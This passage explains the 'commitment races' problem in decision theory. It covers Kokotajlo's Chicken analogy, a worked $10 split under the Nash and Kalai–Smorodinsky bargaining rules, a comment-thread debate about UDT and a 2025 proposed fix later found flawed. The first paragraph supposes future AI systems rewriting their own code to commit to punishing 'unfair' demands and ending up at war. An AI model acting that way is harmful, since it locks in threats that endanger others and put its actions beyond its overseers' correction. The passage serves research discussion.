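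Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) compares this to a game of Chicken in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If both do it, they crash. Kokotajlo worries most about future AI systems that could commit themselves just by altering their own code. Two such systems might each resolve to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, but have different standards of fairness, and so end up at war when they meet.

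Kokotajlo mentions two standards from bargaining theory, which can conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and Bob has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most they could have got, which is $10 for Alice and $5 for Bob, so she gets $6.67 and he gets $3.33. If Alice has committed to the second rule and Bob to the first, their demands add up to $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully even though both rules are reasonable.

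Kokotajlo argues that capable agents might foresee this problem and still commit too soon, because each gains by committing a little sooner than the others, even though they would all be better off if everyone thought for longer first. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

In the comments on Demski's 2019 post, one reader argued that opponents can't exploit an agent for thinking longer. Suppose a clever driver deliberately becomes a madman who never swerves, expecting the agent to give way. The reader argued that the agent should crash into him, because a clever driver would foresee the crash and never become a madman. Dai answered that the agent would have to disregard its own proof that the other driver won't swerve. UDT doesn't do this, and nobody knows how to make an agent do it in general.

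*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should not simulate the other agent until it has made its own commitment, so that the other's commitments can't influence it. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest hope was that the method could keep a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Alice's and Bob's demands overlap by only $1.67, but they lose the whole $10 if neither gives way.
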